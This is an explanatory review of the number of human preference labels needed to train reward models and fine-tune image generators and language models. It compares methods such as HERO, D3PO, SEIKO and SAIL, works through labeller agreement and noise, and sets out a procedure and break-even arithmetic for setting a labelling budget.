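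Three people each trained one HERO model per prompt and then graded the images from every method. The results therefore measure how well HERO satisfied the person who trained it, which makes them a fair test of personal taste but a weaker test of general quality. Success rates on the rose and cat prompts also varied a lot between people, with a standard deviation of 12 to 13 points.

Collecting labels wasn't always the cheapest way to improve the pictures. Rewriting the train-window prompt raised success from 41% to 94% without any training. On the narcissus task, DreamBooth came close to HERO, and it reached 94% with one choice of prompts. Training with PickScore, which is based on half a million labels about general taste, made the train-window pictures slightly worse, perhaps because people usually prefer a landscape without a window frame in it. For this task, 512 labels about the picture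 someone wanted were more useful.

The claim that HERO needs a quarter of the feedback comes from a fifth task, drawing a normal hand. The original model succeeded 11.9% of the time, and HERO reached 34.2% after 1,152 judgements. *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best earlier method, D3PO, which reached 33.3% with 5,000 judgements, about 4.3 times as many as HERO. But different people graded the two methods' hands, and a slightly stricter standard in either study would change the ratio. Both methods still drew about two thirds of hands wrongly.

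HERO keeps using the saved noise after training, so part of its success comes from better starting points rather than a better model. It also trains on one prompt at a time, though some of what it learns applies to other prompts. After training on one suggestive prompt to avoid nudity, it produced safe images for 14 other risky prompts 87% of the time, up from 57.5%. If nothing carried over between prompts, covering 1,000 of them would take 512,000 judgements, about as many as the large datasets contain.

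### Larger changes to image generators

D3PO makes DPO practical for image generators. Ordinary DPO would have to keep the calculations for every denoising step in memory, which could take more than 100 gigabytes. Yang and colleagues treated each step as a separate decision and assumed that every step towards the preferred image was better than the matching step towards the other. One label then provides a training example for each of 20 steps, but the extra examples add no information about what the person wants.

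D3PO used more labels for broader tasks: 5,000 judgements for hands, 10,000 for making images safer and about 40,000 comparisons for matching images to a wide range of prompts. To test prompt matching, raters compared images from four models on 300 new prompts. They preferred D3PO's images 56% of the time and the original model's 15%, with two other fine-tuning methods sharing the rest. Yang and colleagues chose these budgets in advance, so smaller ones might have done nearly as well.

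Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, added an optimism bonus to the reward in a method called SEIKO. After each round of feedback, the generator learns to maximise

average of [r(x) + g(x)] − α · KL(π, π_start) − β · KL(π, π_previous)

where r is the reward model's score and g, the bonus, is an estimate of how wrong that score could be. The first penalty is the usual one for moving away from the starting model, and the second limits how far the generator moves in one round.

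In a test with 15,360 aesthetic scores, collected in four rounds of increasing size, SEIKO reached an average score of 8.17. Training a reward model on one batch of images from the starting generator led to 7.22, and two simpler online methods reached 6.13 and 6.24. In this test, collecting feedback during training was worse than using a fixed batch unless the method also explored carefully.

All 15,360 scores came from an automatic scorer trained on more than 400,000 human ratings, so the experiment is evidence about how to collect feedback but not about how many people to hire. Uehara and colleagues also proved that when the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the average shortfall is roughly proportional to d/√n, where n is the number of scores, so halving the shortfall takes about four times as many scores.

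Newer methods replace some human labels with the generator's own. *SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) first trained a generator on 50,000 of the 851,000 human comparisons that Diffusion-DPO used. The generator then produced eight images for each new prompt, picked the best and worst by its own implied reward, and trained on those pairs mixed with the human-labeled ones. After three rounds with Stable Diffusion 1.5, it scored higher than Diffusion-DPO on most automatic metrics, but slightly lower on PickScore.

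The result before any self-labelling is more useful for setting a budget. With 6% of the human labels, the generator achieved about 40% of Diffusion-DPO's gain on PickScore and on ImageReward, another automatic scorer. SDXL, a larger generator, achieved 59% of the gain on PickScore and 74% on ImageReward. By these scores, the first 50,000 labels therefore added far more per label than the next 800,000.

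*RPO* (2025) also found that combining 100,000 human comparisons with 100,000 synthetic ones was more data-efficient than using 200,000 human comparisons. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) requires no new labels. It damages part of a real image and treats the original as the preferred version. This produced 512 training pairs in about 52 processor-hours. But it used PickScore to select which pairs to keep, so it still depends on the human choices PickScore was trained on.

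### Do more labels keep helping?

More labels usually improve a reward model on data like its training data. Shen and colleagues measured this on four datasets and found the largest gain on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where each doubling of the labels added 2.4 to 4.7 points of accuracy on average, depending on the model. Larger reward models gained less.

The gains from more data often disappeared on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, and adding data sometimes lowered scores. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from Anthropic's chatbot dataset. A buyer should therefore check that a dataset suits the task before paying for a larger one.

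Labelling answers to new prompts also seems to help more than labelling more answers to old prompts. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to recognise correct solutions to 11,000 mathematics questions. For the same total number of solutions, training on more questions worked better than training on more solutions to each question. These labels recorded whether an answer was correct, so the result might not hold for matters of taste.

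A better reward model doesn't guarantee a better policy. Hou and colleagues trained policies on more than 200,000 prompts and found that most of the improvement came early, even though the reward model's score kept rising. Larger policies also gained less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests was 4.4 points for a policy with 9 billion parameters and 1.9 for one with 200 billion. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that policies got worse when the share of newly collected prompts rose from 10% to 20% or 50%. The extra prompts came without human labels, so neither result means that more labels are useless. The results do suggest that training the policy for longer can't make up for an inaccurate reward model.

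At a much larger scale, the benefit of more labels depends on what they are for. Wang, Lin and colleagues (*WorldPM*, 2025) trained reward models on 15 million pairs of forum answers, treating the answer with more votes as the better one. With more data, the models kept getting better at spotting answers with deliberate errors, but they did not improve consistently on tests of subjective preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models became less sensitive to style, while the people and AI judges behind some of those tests still favoured longer or richer answers.

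Training on forum votes first can also reduce the number of labels a project has to buy. Researchers trained models on votes, then fine-tuned them on human-labeled datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 examples. The training on votes helped most when human labels were scarce.

In Aouad and colleagues' formula, which gives a more regular pattern, the gain in reward grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 100,000 to 200,000 comparisons therefore adds about 90% as much reward as going from 10,000 to 20,000, but costs ten times as much. When Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed a third of the simulated labels, the formula still explained about 95% of the variation, so the pattern doesn't depend on perfectly consistent labellers.

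### The cost of disagreement

Part of the budget goes on disagreement. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two answers most people prefer and takes a majority vote. If each label is right with probability p, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a majority of n labels is wrong:

chance of a wrong majority ≤ exp(−2n · (p − 0.5)²)

To bring this below 5%, it is enough to have

n ≥ log(20) / (2 · (p − 0.5)²)

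| Chance that a label is right | Labels that are always enough | Labels actually needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 3 |
| 75% | 24 | 9 |
| 60% | 150 | about 67 |

Because the inequality holds for any p, it overestimates the number of labels needed, and an exact calculation gives the smaller numbers in the last column. Near-ties are still expensive. At 17 cents a label, settling one pair at 60% would cost about $11, and 10,000 such pairs would cost more than $110,000.

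A reward model avoids most of this cost because it doesn't need enough labels to settle each pair separately. Suppose people prefer the more detailed answer 60% of the time, whatever the prompt. For each of 150 prompts, the developer collects one label comparing a detailed answer with a plain one. No single label is reliable, but together they show that people tend to prefer detail, and the reward model can apply this tendency to thousands of unlabelled pairs. One label per pair is therefore often enough for training.

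The approach works only for patterns that many pairs share. It can't determine a preference that applies to one unusual prompt. More labels also don't correct a mistake that most labellers share, just as more labels from a biased machine judge don't remove its bias.

Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels at random to test how well reward models tolerate noise. Most of the models kept more than 90% of their original accuracy, but one kept only 79%. A model that started at 70% accuracy and kept 79% of it would be right about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

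The reward models also became less confident. If people choose the better answer 84% of the time and 30% of the labels are then reversed, they appear to choose it only 64% of the time. The order of the answers stays the same, but learning that order equally well takes about six times as many labels, by the rule that a label with error rate e is worth (1 − 2e)² of an error-free one.

The same rule helps decide whether to repeat a label or label a new pair. If each label is right 84% of the time, a single label is worth 0.46 of an error-free one. The majority vote of three labels is right 93% of the time and worth 0.74, or 0.25 per label. Labelling new pairs therefore gives almost twice as much information per label as labelling the same pair three times, provided that the new pairs are about as useful and cost no more to read.

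Repeated labels are more useful for test sets, where each answer has to be reliable. *MER 2026* (2026) had three people choose between two descriptions of the emotion in each of 1,000 videos and kept only the 380 with a consensus, so each test item took about eight labels. MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses, has four labels for each of its 10,461 comparisons, two from experts and two from crowdworkers. This makes it possible to study disagreement, but the same number of labels could have covered nearly 42,000 pairs with one label each.

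### How often people agree

Agreement varies widely between tasks. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) had three people compare the same 400 pairs of images, and *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) measured agreement on tutors' replies to pupils' mistakes. If a is the agreement rate, every pair is equally difficult and people make independent mistakes, then a label is right with probability

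p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

and Hoeffding's inequality gives at most 6 / (2a − 1) labels to settle a pair.

| What people judged | Agreement | Implied chance that a label is right | Labels that are always enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers, same person three days later | 68% | 80% | 17 |
| InstructGPT's answers | 73% | 84% | 14 |
| Stiennon and colleagues' summaries | 76% | 86% | 12 |
| Legal answers | About 80% | 89% | 10 |
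| Images, leaving out ties | 84% | 91% | 9 |
| Tutors' replies in mathematics | 93% | 96% | 7 |

The first row comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which asked ten people to repeat 75 of their choices. They chose the same answer again 74% of the time when they had originally found it much better, but only 59% of the time when they had found it slightly better. Hiring more careful labellers can't remove this disagreement, because people don't always repeat their own choices.

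Some of the rates are less certain than they look. The tutoring rate comes from only 57 pairs, and the rate for legal answers comes from about 67, a 5% sample of the dataset. The image rate leaves out every case where either person chose a tie. With ties counted as a third option, Fleiss' kappa was only 0.49, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### A procedure for setting the budget

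A developer can first check whether a better prompt or a few examples would solve the problem and, if not, begin with a pilot of one or two thousand labels. Having two people independently label 200 of the output pairs measures their agreement to within about 6 percentage points. If agreement is close to 50%, clearer instructions will probably help more than additional labels. The pilot also gives the real price of a label, including the time people take to read the outputs.

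The next step is a learning curve. The developer sets aside 2,000 labels for testing and trains reward models on, say, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 of the others. Plotting accuracy against the number of labels on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same distance, makes the gain per doubling easy to see. If that gain is g points, one more point takes roughly

extra labels = n · (2^(1/g) − 1)

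where n is the number of labels so far. At Stiennon and colleagues' 1.1 points per doubling, a team with 8,000 labels would need about 7,000 more, or $1,200 worth at 17 cents each. A team with 64,000 would need 56,000 more, at a cost of about $9,600.

Random subsets work for offline feedback, but not for labels collected during training, because earlier labels influenced which outputs people saw later. With online feedback, the developer should save the policy after each round and compare the saved versions. The test labels should also cover outputs of the current policy.

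Developers should set the stopping rule before the results come in. For example, they might stop if two successive doublings of the number of labels each bring less than the smallest improvement worth paying for, since one flat result could be chance. They should also compare the reward model's accuracy with the ceiling set by disagreement between labellers. If two labellers agree 73% of the time, that ceiling is about 84%, so a curve that levels off at 82% has little room left to improve. If it levels off at 65%, the cause may be old outputs, too few prompts or a reward model that is too small.

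Measuring reward model accuracy is a cheap way to draw the curve, but the final decision should depend on people's comparisons of the policies. These comparisons need new prompts and, if possible, people who did not give the training labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 200 comparisons if the true win rate is 60%, 800 if it is 55% and 4,900 if it is 52%. Confirming a small improvement can therefore cost more than producing it. The developer should keep one set of prompts for a single final test, because choosing among many versions on the same prompts makes the winner look better than it is.

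People's comparisons may not reveal that the policy has lost other abilities. In one of Hou and colleagues' runs, the score on competition mathematics rose from 48.2 to 53.3, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 71.4 to 69.4. The developer should run the same standard tests before and after training and decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable. For image generators, the developer can also usefully measure how varied the pictures are. Hiranaka and colleagues found that HERO's pictures became slightly less varied.

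Finally, the developer can work out whether choosing pairs with a selection rule would pay. Suppose random selection needs n labels at a price of c each, and the rule has a label efficiency of s, so that it needs only n/s. If building and testing the rule costs F, and the extra computing costs k per selected label, the break-even point is

n = F / (c · (1 − 1/s) − k/s)

The table uses an assumed F of $10,000 and a k of 0.2 cents, in line with the earlier estimate of 14 cents for 64 pairs.

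| Label efficiency | Break-even at 17 cents a label | Break-even at $5 a label |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 375,000 labels | 12,000 labels |
| 2 | 119,000 labels | 4,000 labels |
| 10 | 65,000 labels | 2,200 labels |

At crowdworkers' prices, a selection rule that cut the number of labels tenfold still wouldn't pay for itself in a project that needed only 50,000 labels with random selection. With expert labels at $5 each, a rule that halved the number would pay for itself after 4,000 labels. A rule that does no better than random selection never pays for itself, whatever the labels cost.
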